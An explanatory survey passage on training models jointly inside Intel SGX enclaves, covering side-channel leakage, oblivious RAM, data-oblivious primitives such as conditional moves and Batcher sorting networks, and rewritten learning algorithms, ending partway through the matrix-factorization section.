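# Oblivious multi-party machine learning on trusted processors, and contamination attacks on the shared model

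## Joint training on private data, and what a trusted processor hides

Oblivious multi-party machine learning lets several organisations, called parties, train one model on their combined data without revealing that data to each other or to the owner of the computer that does the training. Common examples in the literature are hospitals that pool patient records, because a single hospital sees too few cases of most diseases to learn much from its own files, and banks that pool loan applications to better predict who will repay. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, list three obstacles to sharing the data directly: the parties may be competitors, regulation may forbid it, and the data is private.

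A party's dataset is essentially a table. Each row is a record, which describes one person, such as a patient or an applicant. One column, the label, holds what the model should learn to predict, such as whether a customer defaulted. The other columns are attributes, such as age, marital status or payment history. The model is a formula that predicts a record's label from its attributes, using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means choosing parameters that make these predictions fit the examples in the training set. The parties hold back other records for testing, and the model's validation error is the share of these it gets wrong. This error will be high if the model has merely memorised its training set.

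Many models are trained by gradient descent. The program starts with arbitrary parameters θ and computes the gradient g, which lists the rate at which the average error on the training set changes with each parameter. It then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error, θ ← θ − ηg, where η sets the step size, and repeats, usually passing over the whole training set many times. Because the error is averaged over records, the gradient is too, and it doesn't matter which party each record came from.

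### Three routes to a joint model

The oldest approach is secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which the parties exchange messages according to a cryptographic protocol and learn the result of an agreed computation but nothing else about each other's inputs. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) explains the standard definition of security by describing an ideal world where every party sends its input to an incorruptible outsider, who does the computation and returns the result. A protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than in that ideal world. Nobody has to trust a machine or its manufacturer, but training is slow because most protocols turn each multiplication into cryptographic work, and training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) emphasizes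 how difficult it is to construct highly efficient protocols. By 2021, Lindell could cite commercial products that use MPC, though still with a performance penalty.

Federated learning leaves each party's data where it is. A coordinator sends the current parameters to all parties, each party computes an update on its own records and sends back only the update, and the coordinator averages the updates and starts the next round. This works because the parties can compute a sum over all the records in pieces. It also has little computational overhead, since each party does ordinary arithmetic on its own computers. But the parties see the model's parameters at every intermediate stage, as Hayes and Ohrimenko note of distributed training in general. And because each update is derived from private records, anyone who reads it may learn something about those records.

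Oblivious training takes the third route, which is to use trusted processors. A trusted processor isolates chosen code and data from all other software on the machine and encrypts them. The parties agree on a training program and send their encrypted data to a server with such a processor, typically in a commercial cloud. The program decrypts the data inside the protected area and trains on it there. The processor serves almost as Lindell's incorruptible outsider, except that the parties have to trust the company that made it. In return, training is faster. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports overheads several orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier MPC-based approaches.

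### Inside an enclave

The processors in that work have Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). Costan and Devadas write in *Intel SGX Explained* that SGX aims to protect the confidentiality and integrity of a computation on a machine where all the privileged software may be malicious. Privileged software includes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer. On an ordinary machine, the kernel, the hypervisor and the cloud company that administers them can all read any part of a program's memory.

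SGX sets aside a range of memory, called an enclave, for a program's code and data. *Observing and Preventing Leakage in MapReduce* (Ohrimenko, Costa and colleagues, 2015) describes the mechanisms that protect the enclave. A joint training run uses them in roughly this order.

1. The server loads the training program into the enclave, and the processor computes a cryptographic digest of what it has loaded, a short number that would differ if the code differed.
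2. The processor signs the digest with a secret key that only the processor holds. A hospital far away checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the program it reviewed. This is remote attestation.
3. The hospital opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave and sends its records through it. The cloud company carries the traffic but has no key to it.
4. Other software can start the enclave's code only at fixed entry points. The processor blocks every outside attempt to read or write the enclave's memory, even when the attempt comes from the operating system.
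5. The data is in plaintext only inside the processor package, that is, in the chip's registers and caches. When the processor moves a cache line (a block of 64 bytes) out to main memory, it encrypts the line and protects it against tampering, so somebody who probes the memory chips finds only ciphertext.

The hospital therefore has to trust the chip and the training program. If protecting the contents of its data were enough, it would not also have to trust the operating system, the hypervisor or the cloud company's staff.

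### What the encryption leaves visible

An enclave still depends on the hostile operating system for memory, storage and network connections, and an outsider can observe how it uses them. The easiest place to do this is the page table, which the operating system uses to assign physical memory to programs in 4-kilobyte pages. Under SGX, the operating system still controls this table. An attacker can therefore mark a page as unavailable, and when the enclave next accesses that page, the processor halts the enclave and reports a page fault. SGX clears the last twelve bits of the faulting address, so the attacker learns which page the enclave tried to access but not which of its 4,096 bytes.

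An attacker can also observe memory accesses in finer detail. Memory chips need an address to find data, so a probe on the wires between processor and memory can record which cache lines the enclave reads and writes, although it can't read their contents. Software that shares a cache with the enclave can often infer similar information from timing. In *TENNOR*, a recent system for private neural-network training, Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) therefore assume an attacker who sees memory accesses both by page and by cache line. The size and order of disk and network accesses also remain visible, however well the enclave encrypts the data. The whole observable sequence of memory, disk and network accesses is the program's trace.

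Intel did not promise to prevent side channels, which are indirect ways a computation can reveal its secrets. *SGAxe*, by Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, quotes the company's position that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer". The importance of this concession became clearer in 2015.

That year Xu, Cui and Peinado, in *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, tested how much information an operating system can extract from page faults alone. Their simplest example is a program that calls one function to greet male users and another to greet female users. If the two functions are on different pages, the fault reveals the user's sex. Real programs put many functions on a page, so a single fault is ambiguous, but a short sequence of faults, usually two or three pages long, tends to identify one function. The attacker first studies the program's code offline to find memory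 accesses that depend on the input. Then, while the program runs, the operating system removes access to a few chosen pages and logs every fault.

They tried this on prototypes of Haven and InkTag, two systems that shield applications from the operating system. Haven is designed for SGX, while InkTag uses a trusted hypervisor instead. One target was FreeType, a library that draws letters on a screen. Each letter takes a different path through the drawing code, and the number of faults on the selected pages identifies it. The attackers fed FreeType the whole of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 39,719 words, and recovered the text exactly in all ten runs on each system. They also attacked the spelling checker Hunspell, which touches the same pages when it looks up a word as when it loads that word into the dictionary. On Haven they recovered 64% of the words exactly, and 89% when they used a language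 model to choose between the remaining candidates. They obtained recognisable outlines of pictures from an image decoder, which takes a shortcut through uniform areas.

Older cache attacks had to average over many runs to remove noise, which largely confined them to targets such as cryptographic keys. Page faults carry no noise, so one run was enough. The attack slows the victim down, by a factor of 3.7 for FreeType on Haven and 32 on InkTag. Xu and colleagues did not model the speed of real SGX hardware, so whether an operator would notice the delay is an open question. I would not rely much on the delay as a defence, though, since the attacker here is whoever runs the operating system. The attacker also needs to know the program, but this is hardly an obstacle in joint training, where the parties circulate the code so that everyone can review it.

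In the second demonstration of 2015, Ohrimenko and colleagues assumed that the processor hid all local work perfectly, and they looked only at the volume of encrypted network traffic, not at the enclave's memory. They studied MapReduce, a common scheme for processing large datasets on many machines. Some machines, the mappers, read records and emit key-value pairs, such as an age group and a count of one. Other machines, the reducers, each collect all pairs with a given key and combine them. An observer cannot read the pairs but can count how many travel from mapper m to reducer r and record the counts in a matrix A[m, r].

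If the mappers handle one record at a time, each row of the matrix represents one person and shows which reducer received that person's data. The column totals give the size of each group, which an observer can compare with public statistics to identify the groups. The experiment ran three routine jobs on 2.5 million records from the 1990 United States census, counting people by age group, by place of birth and by marital status. Combining the three matrices gave all three attributes for every record. An observer could learn that person number 1,326,457 had never married, or that the file contained exactly one divorced teenager born in Oceania. With a log of New York taxi rides, someone who had seen a passenger get into a cab on a particular corner in Queens could find the address in Brooklyn where the ride ended. The jobs' results contained only totals and none of these details.

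Those attacks depend partly on how the system handles its input. Unmodified Hadoop, the standard software for MapReduce, lets an attacker feed in records one at a time, whereas VC3, a version of Hadoop for SGX, enforces a fixed batch size. With batches of about 240,000 census records, the observer got only a distribution of values for each batch. But the file was sorted by state, so each batch's traffic described the residents of a few particular states. Padding the traffic with dummy pairs would add a large overhead, since each mapper in the taxi data would have to send 125,000 pairs to every reducer. The remedy proposed in the same study combines shuffling with a more carefully chosen amount of padding, and its most secure form added an average overhead of 7%. Dinh, Saxena and colleagues, in *M2R*, likewise found that protecting the individual map and reduce units leaves several channels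 through which information can leak.

Training programs have the same weakness, although neither demonstration attacked one. They also branch and look up table entries, and whenever the branch or entry depends on a patient's attributes, the trace contains information about that patient.

### Oblivious RAM and its price

Goldreich and Ostrovsky introduced a general solution, oblivious RAM (ORAM), long before SGX. ORAM sits between a program and its memory and disguises every access. Qu and colleagues describe it as adding extra reads and writes and repeatedly reshuffling the data, so that an observer can count the operations but cannot tell what they were for.

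Path ORAM, a widely used version, stores the data in a binary tree whose nodes are buckets with room for a few blocks each. It assigns every block to a random leaf and records the assignments in a private table called the position map. To fetch a block, the program reads every bucket on the path from the root to the block's leaf, assigns the block to a new random leaf, then re-encrypts the path and writes it back. Blocks that do not fit stay in a small private store until there is room. The observer sees a series of random paths and cannot tell from them whether two requests were for the same block.

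If about a million blocks (2²⁰) are stored in a tree with as many leaves and four slots per bucket, each path has 21 buckets, so each access reads 84 slots and writes 84. One pass over a million records takes about 176 million transfers, and gradient descent makes many passes. In an enclave, an attacker can also watch accesses to the position map and the private store, so protecting them adds further work.

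Much of ORAM's overhead is unnecessary for training. A program that reads its records in the same order on every pass reveals only how many records there are and how often it reads them, so that order doesn't need hiding. Only the irregular accesses that depend on a record's values do, and a programmer who knows the algorithm can often rewrite just those. The resulting program is data-oblivious, meaning that its trace reveals nothing about the private data beyond facts the parties have agreed to reveal. Such tailored programs can be much faster than ORAM. On very large output layers, Qu and colleagues measured their own design at 13 to 470 times the speed of a Path ORAM baseline on a recent Intel processor.

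### An observer and a dishonest participant

Even if the rewriting succeeds completely and the cloud company learns nothing from the trace, the parties can still harm each other. In an example from Hayes and Ohrimenko, a bank could alter its loan application data so that the joint model rejects applicants of a certain race or sex, and then take on the customers its competitors turn away. The attack works even though they assume the server runs the right code and leaks nothing, because the bank alters only its own data, before sending it.

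The same gap exists in MPC, and Lindell says it is often misunderstood. Even in the ideal world with the incorruptible outsider, a party may submit any input it likes. If two people want to find out who earns more without disclosing their salaries, the one who earns less can enter the largest possible number and then follow the protocol honestly, which produces a false answer even though the computation is correct and private.

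An enclave's protections don't stop a bank from submitting false records. Remote attestation shows which program ran, and encryption with integrity checks shows that nobody changed the records in transit, but neither shows whether the records were true when the bank sent them. Hiding the trace doesn't help either, because a data-oblivious program must look the same from outside whether the values are true or false. Confidentiality also makes manipulation harder to detect, because the other banks cannot inspect the dishonest bank's records. Lindell suggests requiring signed inputs and checking the signatures during the computation. This would work for a salary if the employer signed the figure, but a bank that signs its own loan files can also sign falsified ones.

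## The 2016 design: the attacker, the definition of data-obliviousness and the building blocks

In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, Ohrimenko and colleagues describe a system for joint training whose memory accesses look the same whatever the records contain. They rewrote five learning algorithms for it, including decision trees and neural networks. All five use a few small operations that compare, choose, look up and sort values without revealing anything about the data, and most of the security argument concerns these operations.

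### The protocol

Suppose several hospitals want a joint model. They proceed as follows.

1. The hospitals agree on the training program and on the public parameters, meaning the facts that the computation may reveal. Ohrimenko and colleagues give the size of the dataset as an example.
2. An enclave with the agreed program starts up in the cloud data centre.
3. Each hospital checks the enclave by remote attestation.
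4. Each hospital encrypts its dataset with a key of its own and uploads the ciphertext to the cloud.
5. Each hospital passes its key to the enclave over a channel that ends inside it.
6. The enclave decrypts the datasets and trains the model on all of them.
7. The enclave encrypts the finished model and releases the output key to all the hospitals.

Because the keys travel separately from the data, the cloud can store the ciphertext without being able to decrypt it, and a hospital that is unhappy with the attestation can withhold its key. Separate storage also suits the hardware, which protects only a limited amount of memory. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the memory protection in Intel's Skylake processors, which the 2016 system used. By default it covers 128 megabytes, and programs can use 96 of them. A larger dataset has to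 stay outside the enclave and enter piece by piece, so the order in which the enclave fetches the pieces becomes part of the trace.

The first step is important because the processor doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from sending out a patient's record in plaintext. The hospitals have to rule that out by reviewing the code before they hand over any keys.

### The attacker

The attacker in this design controls all the software in the data centre, including the operating system and the hypervisor, and all the hardware except the processor chip. The attacker can read, alter or replay anything that leaves the chip for memory, disk or the network, and can also interrupt the enclave at will and cause the page faults that Xu and colleagues exploited. This covers both malware in the kernel and an administrator who physically probes the server.

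The design leaves out several attacks, including those based on timing. The trace records which addresses the program accesses and in what order, but not the time between accesses. Some processor instructions, such as division, can take longer for some numbers than for others, so a program with a regular trace might still reveal something to an attacker who can measure time precisely. This exclusion looks more serious now than in 2016. *Obelix* (Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can even single-step code in a trusted execution environment, the general term for protected areas such as enclaves.

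The design also excludes power analysis, in which the attacker infers what a chip is doing from the electricity it draws, and attacks that physically open the chip, where the data is in plaintext. Denial of service is out of scope because nothing can stop the owner of a server from unplugging it. This exclusion matters in the last step of the protocol, when the enclave sends the output key to everyone. The operator carries those messages, so an operator colluding with one hospital could deliver that hospital's message and drop the others.

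Finally, the design does not limit what the finished model reveals. Every hospital receives the model and can study it indefinitely, and a model that has partly memorised its training records may reveal some of them. Hiding the trace doesn't prevent this, because the leak is in the result the parties asked for. MPC has the same limitation, since the incorruptible outsider in Lindell's ideal world also returns the result, including any private information it contains.

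### A definition by simulation

It is hard to prove directly that a trace reveals nothing, because that would seem to require listing everything an attacker might try to infer. Cryptographers instead ask whether someone who has never seen the data could have produced the same trace.

Call the private records D and the public parameters p. Running the training program produces a trace τ(D, p), which lists the reads and writes with their addresses. The program is data-oblivious if there is a second program, the simulator S, that receives only p and produces a trace that no feasible test can tell apart from the real one:

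S(p) ≈ τ(D, p), for every dataset D that fits the public parameters.

If the attacker sees the result y of the computation, the simulator also receives y, and the condition becomes S(p, y) ≈ τ(D, p). This is sensible because an attacker who already has y learns nothing new from a trace that depends only on y.

The simulator has no access to the records, so its trace can't contain anything about them beyond p and y. Suppose real traces contained more, such as whether patient 17 has diabetes. Someone who knew the diagnosis could then distinguish real traces from simulated ones by checking whether they matched it, since a simulated trace would match only by chance. So if no test can distinguish them, real traces don't contain the diagnosis either.

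Suppose a program counts the diabetic patients in a file of four records. It reads each record and, if the patient is diabetic, adds one to a counter in memory. If the second and third patients are diabetic, the trace is: read record 1, read record 2, write counter, read record 3, write counter, read record 4. A simulator is given the number of records but not the positions of the writes, so it cannot produce the correct trace for every file. The program is therefore not data-oblivious.

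To fix this, the program adds either one or zero to the counter after reading each record and writes the counter back each time. The trace is then a read followed by a write, four times, regardless of who is ill. The simulator can produce the same sequence by going through four invented records. The writes that leave the counter unchanged are called dummy writes, and their only purpose is to make the trace regular.

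The definition also determines what the parties must fix or disclose in advance. Many training programs stop when the error no longer falls, so the number of passes depends on the data. The parties must either set that number beforehand or accept that it becomes public. The sizes of intermediate results can also reveal information. A program that copies the diabetic patients into a separate list of exactly the right length reveals how many there are, even if every step that builds the list is data-oblivious. To hide this number, the program would have to pad the list to a length that everyone may know.

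A program made of data-oblivious steps with public sizes is itself data-oblivious if it keeps the intermediate results inside the enclave. This holds because its simulator can run the steps' simulators one after another. A programmer can therefore prove that a few small operations are data-oblivious and build a training algorithm out of them.

### Every write needs fresh encryption

The repaired counting program accesses addresses in a regular pattern, but it would still leak every diagnosis if the same number at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. For each healthy patient, the program writes the same number back to the same address. An attacker with a probe on the memory would therefore see the ciphertext stay the same after each healthy patient and change after each diabetic one.

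Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore assume that the processor encrypts every write afresh, so that writing an old value back looks the same as writing a new one. All the dummy writes depend on this assumption. Because fresh encryption also makes the ciphertexts differ from run to run, the definition requires traces to be indistinguishable rather than identical.

The Skylake processors satisfied the assumption, and Gueron explains how. The encryption unit sits between the processor's caches and main memory and handles one 64-byte cache line at a time. Every line has a 56-bit counter, called its version, which changes at each write. The unit splits the line into four 16-byte blocks and encrypts block j as

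C = P ⊕ AES(K; address, j, version),

where P is the plaintext, K is a secret key and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. AES is a standard cipher whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The plaintext doesn't enter the cipher at all. The cipher only produces a mask, and a line gets a new mask at each write because its version has changed. Two writes of the same number thus give unrelated ciphertexts. The scheme would fail if a version ever came round again at the same address, but Gueron calculates that this would take at least about eight years of continuous writing on a dedicated machine.

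The unit also checks that whatever it reads back is what it last wrote. It computes an authentication tag for each line and protects the versions with a tree of further counters and tags whose root stays on the chip. If an attacker replaces a line with an older copy, the unit detects a mismatch and locks the memory, and the machine hangs until somebody reboots it. Without this check, an attacker could restore earlier values unnoticed and make the training program continue from data of the attacker's choosing. Gueron measured the slowdown from the whole mechanism by running a Go-playing benchmark with ten inputs. It ranged from 2.2% to 14% and averaged 5.5%.

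Gueron states that the unit is not an oblivious RAM, so the addresses stay visible. The checking also adds accesses of its own, and reading one line with a full check touches six lines in main memory. But the unit derives the locations of these extra accesses from the address of the data, so they shouldn't reveal anything to an observer that the program's own accesses don't.

The assumption no longer holds on Intel's newer processors. Intel (2026) states that, under a given key, the same plaintext at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

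### Choosing without branching

An ordinary program makes a choice by branching, which means that it jumps to one piece of code or another. Code sits in memory like everything else, so an observer can see which piece the processor fetches. The function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers, normally contains such a branch:

```
if x > y:
    return x
else:
    return y
```

The 2016 design replaces the branch with two operations on registers, the small storage cells inside the processor that no outsider can watch. The first, ogreater, compares two values and returns 1 if the first is larger and 0 otherwise. The second, omove, takes a condition and two values and returns the first value if the condition is 1 and the second if it is 0. It relies on the processor's conditional-move instruction, which copies a value or leaves it alone depending on a condition, but executes either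 way. The function then becomes:

```
c = ogreater(x, y)
return omove(c, x, y)
```

With x = 3 and y = 8, ogreater returns 0 and omove returns 8. With the numbers reversed, ogreater returns 1 and omove again returns 8. In both cases the processor loads both numbers before comparing them and fetches the same instructions in the same order, and the only difference is a bit inside the chip.

The same two operations can remove any branch, but the program must then compute both sides. If a training program uses different formulas for smokers and non-smokers, it has to compute both results for every patient and use omove to discard one. This adds little work if the formulas are short. If one side of the branch is a long computation that few patients need, most of the work is wasted.

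*Raccoon* (Rane, Lin and Tiwari, 2015), which Ohrimenko and colleagues cite, used conditional moves in this way a year earlier. It obfuscates the execution of programs in general, and Rane, Lin and Tiwari measured it at 8.9 times the speed of GhostRider, an earlier defence against attackers who watch memory accesses. Wichelmann and colleagues have since built a tool that hides both code and data accesses. Such general tools save programmers a lot of rewriting by hand.

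### Looking up a value in an array

Array lookups can leak secrets, as branches can. A program that looks up table[i], where i is a patient's age, reveals the age through the address it reads. The simplest remedy is to read every entry in order on each lookup and use omove to keep the one needed, so an observer sees a complete scan whatever the age. To change an entry in secret, the program scans the table in the same way but also writes every entry back, using dummy writes for all but the one it changes.

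In this design the attacker sees which 64-byte cache line the program accesses, but not which part of the line. A line holds sixteen 4-byte numbers, so the scan only has to access each line once and can skip most entries.

The operation oget uses this to hide a 4-byte read among eight cache lines, or 512 bytes. These lines hold 128 numbers, 16 per line, so number 37, counting from zero, is in the third line. To read it, the program can load one number from each line, for instance 5, 21, 37, 53 and so on up to 117, and pick out the third inside the processor, so that every lookup in the block touches the same eight lines.

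A table of 1,024 numbers needs only eight such steps, or 64 reads instead of 1,024. The number of reads still grows in proportion to the size of the table, so scanning is suited to small tables. A table of about a million numbers fills 65,536 lines, and a single lookup would have to touch them all, whereas the Path ORAM of the previous section reads and writes 168 slots per access.

The shortcut in oget is also safe only if the attacker cannot distinguish positions within a cache line. A program that scanned every entry would remain safe even if the attacker could. *Controlled-Channel Attacks* worked with whole pages of 4,096 bytes, which are much coarser than cache lines. According to *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside* (2016), Intel said that its architecture aims to protect against side channels at the granularity of cache lines, but this is a statement of intent.

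### Sorting by a fixed list of comparisons

Some training steps need the records sorted, for example so that all the entries for one person are next to each other. Sorting can also shuffle records secretly. The program attaches a random number to each record and sorts by these numbers. If the sorting is data-oblivious, nobody outside can tell which record ended up where.

Standard sorting algorithms are unsuitable because each comparison they make depends on the outcome of earlier ones. *Batcher's Algorithm* (Goemans, 2010) gives the example of HeapSort, which arranges the data as a tree and moves left or right depending on which side has the larger key. An observer who follows the movements learns how the records compare. A sorting network instead uses a list of comparisons that is fixed before the data arrives. Each entry is a pair of positions. The program compares the records there and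 puts the smaller in the first position and the larger in the second.

The 2016 design uses the network that K. E. Batcher published in 1968. It rests on a fact that Goemans admits looks incredible at first. If you sort the two halves of a list separately, and then sort the odd-numbered and the even-numbered positions separately, one further round of comparisons between neighbours completes the sort. For four numbers this takes five comparisons in three rounds. Here is the list 4, 9, 7, 2:

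| Round | Positions compared | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 4, 9, 7, 2 |
| 1 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 4, 9, 2, 7 |
| 2 | 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 2, 7, 4, 9 |
| 3 | 2 with 3 | 2, 4, 7, 9 |

After round 1 each half is in order, so the smallest number is in position 1 or 3 and the largest is in position 2 or 4. Round 2 moves the smallest to position 1 and the largest to position 4. Only the middle two can still be out of order, and round 3 sorts them.

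Each comparison uses the operations from the max example. The program loads both numbers, computes c = ogreater(x, y), and gets the smaller number from omove(c, y, x) and the larger from omove(c, x, y). It then writes to both positions, even if neither number has moved. The sorted list 2, 4, 7, 9 therefore causes the same ten reads and ten writes as the list in the table. Fresh encryption prevents an observer from seeing that the writes changed nothing.

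For n = 2ᵏ records, the network has k(k+1)/2 rounds with at most n/2 comparisons each. The total is about n(log₂ n)²/4 comparisons, which is O(n(log n)²). Lang (2023), in *Sorting networks*, counts 63 comparisons for 16 records and 24,063 for 1,024. Two other networks of the same order, bitonic sort and a version of Shellsort, need 28,160 and 31,915 for 1,024 records. Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi proved that networks with only O(n log n) comparisons exist, but the constant factor is so large that Goemans considers Batcher's network more useful for most practical purposes.

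For about a million records (2²⁰), Batcher's network makes roughly 100 million comparisons, while a sorting algorithm that chooses each comparison based on earlier results needs about 20 million. With two reads and two writes per comparison, one sort with Batcher's network requires about 400 million transfers. A single pass through Path ORAM requires 176 million, although that figure excludes the work of protecting the position map and the private store. Sorting large datasets is worthwhile mainly where one sort replaces several passes of irregular accesses.

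### Testing the compiled program

A proof that an algorithm is data-oblivious may not hold for the machine code that the processor runs. A compiler may translate a harmless-looking line into a branch, or a programmer may overlook a lookup that depends on a patient's attributes. Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore also ran their programs under Pin, an Intel instrumentation tool that can record a program's memory accesses, and compared the traces for different inputs.

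The test is closely related to the definition. If a program makes no random choices and its trace is the same for all datasets with the same public parameters, the simulator can be the program itself, run on invented records. Two runs with the same parameters but different traces would show that the program leaks information about its data.

Ohrimenko and colleagues found that the traces were uniform. This supports the proof but can't replace it, because the test covers only the inputs tried, so it could miss a branch that depends on a rare combination of attributes. The traces also contain only addresses, not ciphertexts, so comparing them can't show whether the processor encrypts every write afresh.

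## Five learning algorithms rewritten to hide their memory accesses, and what it cost

Ohrimenko and colleagues used conditional moves, array scans and sorting networks to rewrite k-means clustering, support vector machines, neural networks, decision trees and matrix factorization. Hiding memory accesses added about 1% to the running time of support vector machines but made matrix factorization more than a hundred times slower. The slowdown depends mainly on how much of an algorithm's work already happens in an order that the data can't influence.

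### K-means

K-means divides records into k groups of similar records. It needs no labels, so hospitals could use it to look for types of patient that nobody has defined yet. Each record is a point with d coordinates, and each group has a centroid, the average of its points. The program starts with k arbitrary centroids. It assigns every point to the nearest centroid, recomputes each centroid, and repeats both steps a fixed number of times.

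Finding the nearest centroid reveals little, because the program has to compute the distance to all k centroids anyway. It only needs to track the smallest distance with a conditional move instead of a branch. But to compute the averages, the program keeps a running sum and a count for each group. Ordinary code adds a point only to its own group's sum, so the address of that sum reveals the point's group. Since the patients in a group are similar, an observer who knows one patient's diagnosis could guess the others'.

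The oblivious version updates all k sums for every point. Suppose there are three groups and the point (4, 7) belongs to the second. The program adds (4, 7) to the second sum and 1 to its count, and adds zeros to the sums and counts of the other two groups. An ordinary program does about kd multiplications per point to find the distances, then d additions to update one sum. The dummy updates raise the number of additions to kd, so the total arithmetic at most roughly doubles.

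### Support vector machines

A support vector machine, in its simplest form, separates two classes, such as customers who repaid a loan and customers who defaulted. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The model is a list of weights w, one per attribute, and it predicts the class of a record x from the sign of w·x, the sum of the attributes multiplied by their weights. Training aims for y(w·x) ≥ 1, which means that the prediction is right with some margin to spare. If a record fails this test, a common training rule changes the weights to

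w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηyx,

where η is the step size and λ controls how strongly training keeps the weights small. A record that passes the test adds nothing to the weights, so ordinary code skips it.

An observer can see the skip in the trace and learn which records the current model gets wrong. Late in training these tend to be the unusual cases, such as a customer with a spotless payment history who defaulted.

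The oblivious version computes the update for every record. If a record passes the test, the program uses a conditional move to replace its label with 0, which makes the term ηyx zero. For example, if w = (1, 0.5) and x = (2, 2), then w·x = 3. If the customer's label is +1, the record passes, so the label becomes 0 and the update adds nothing. If the label is −1, the record fails, so the label stays −1 and the update subtracts ηx from the weights. The program does the same multiplications and writes to the same addresses in both cases.

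Training on small samples works better if the samples are random, and ordinary code gets them by reading records from random positions in the dataset. The oblivious version shuffles the records with a sorting network, which is slow but happens only once per training run, and then reads them in order on every pass.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes a record through layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies an activation function, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. Training runs a record forward through the layers, compares the output with the label, and works backward to find the gradient. Almost all of this is matrix multiplication, which reads every weight in an order that depends only on the sizes of the layers, so its memory trace is the same whether or not an X-ray shows a fracture.

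Ohrimenko and colleagues had to change two details, one of which was how the program encodes the label. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, the program turns the label 7 into a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the place for seven and zeros elsewhere. Ordinary code fills the list with zeros and then writes the 1, and the address of that last write can reveal the label. The oblivious version writes all ten entries, using a comparison to decide whether each is 0 or 1.

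The activation function also needs an oblivious version. Programs often approximate this function with different formulas for different ranges of input, and branch to choose one. The oblivious version evaluates all the formulas and keeps the right result with conditional moves. This adds little to the total work, because it happens once for each output of a layer, whereas the multiplications happen once for each weight.

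Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment doesn't cover other data-dependent steps, such as max pooling, which many image networks use to shrink an image by keeping only the largest number in each small window. The max function of the previous section could find that number without a branch. But the backward pass must send the gradient to the number's original position, and an ordinary write there reveals that position. A programmer could hide it with dummy writes to the whole window, which holds only a few numbers. More work could therefore close the gap, but anyone who puts a modern network into an enclave unchanged will probably leak something.

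### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a record through a series of questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount. The program starts at the root, and the answer at each node determines which of two nodes in the next layer it moves to, until it reaches a leaf with a prediction. The 2016 design protects the use of a finished tree, not its training.

An ordinary program leaks its whole path through the decision tree, because an observer can see which node it reads in each layer. An observer who also knows the question at each node can work out the answers. The path ends in a particular leaf, so the observer learns the prediction too.

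The oblivious version stores each layer of the tree as an array and makes one hidden lookup per layer by scanning the array as described in the previous section. If a record reaches a leaf early, the lookups must still continue to the last layer, because otherwise their number would reveal the layer where the record stopped.

The overhead comes from the lower layers, since each layer can be twice the size of the one above it. A full tree with eleven layers has 1,024 nodes in its last layer, and an ordinary program reads 11 nodes on its way down. Even if each node were a single 4-byte number, the oblivious program would have to touch 131 cache lines, 64 of them in the last layer. Real nodes are larger because each must at least specify an attribute and a threshold. Answering a question also takes very little arithmetic, so the lookups make up a large share of the total work.

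### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization is a standard way to recommend items such as films. It assumes that a short list of numbers, called a profile, can describe each user's tastes, and that another profile of the same length can describe each film. If u is a user's profile and v a film's, the predicted rating is u·v. With u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1), the prediction is 4. If the user gave the film 5 stars, the error is 1, and training adjusts both profiles to reduce it.

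In one iteration of gradient descent, the program computes the error e for each known rating and updates the profile of user i by

uᵢ ← uᵢ + γ(Σ eᵢⱼvⱼ − λuᵢ),

where the sum runs over the films j that user i has rated, γ is the step size and λ keeps the profile small. It updates the film profiles in the same way, with a sum over the users who rated each film.

For each rating, ordinary code fetches the user's profile and the film's profile, and the memory addresses it reads identify the user and the film. The number of stars stays encrypted, but after one iteration an observer has a complete list of who rated what. *Privacy-Preserving Matrix Factorization* (Nikolaenko, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) treats this list as just as secret as the ratings, because earlier work had shown that it can be enough to infer a user's gender.

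The simplest remedy is to go through every user-film pair and multiply its contribution by 1 if a rating exists and by 0 if it doesn't. The order of accesses is then fixed. But most users rate very few films, so nearly all of this work is wasted. Nikolaenko and colleagues say there are typically between ten thousand and a million users, and the same range of items. With 100,000 of each, there would be ten billion pairs, and they consider this much computation impractical for most datasets.

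Their alternative is to bring each rating next to the profiles it needs, using a sorting network. They introduce the idea with a simpler task, counting the ratings of each film. Suppose film 1 has one rating and film 2 has two. The program makes a list with a counter for each film and an entry for each rating, and sorts it by film with the counters first:

counter 1, rating, counter 2, rating, rating

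The program then goes through the list from right to left, adding up the ratings. When it reaches a counter, it stores the total there and starts again from zero. Counter 2 receives 2 and counter 1 receives 1. The program performs the same operation on every entry, and a hidden flag determines whether it adds to the total or stores it. A final sort moves the counters to the front.

In matrix factorization, profiles replace the counters. One iteration of the 2013 algorithm works like this.

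1. The list is in order of users, with each user's profile just before that user's ratings. The program goes from left to right and copies the profile into each rating.
2. It sorts the list by film and copies the film profiles into the ratings in the same way.
3. Each rating now has both profiles beside it, so the program can compute the error and the contributions to the two updates.
4. Going from right to left, it adds up the contributions and updates each film's profile.
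5. It sorts the list by user again and updates the users' profiles.

Each iteration therefore sorts the whole list of users, films and ratings twice. The ratings don't change during training, so the sorts rearrange the list in the same way every time. Nikolaenko and colleagues make the comparisons only once and store the outcomes for later iterations, although the data still has to pass through all the swaps.

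### Equally-interleaved expansion

For greater efficiency, Ohrimenko and colleagues interleave the user and item profiles so that a sequential scan reads each user's profile together with the profiles of the films that user rated. Each iteration has three phases.

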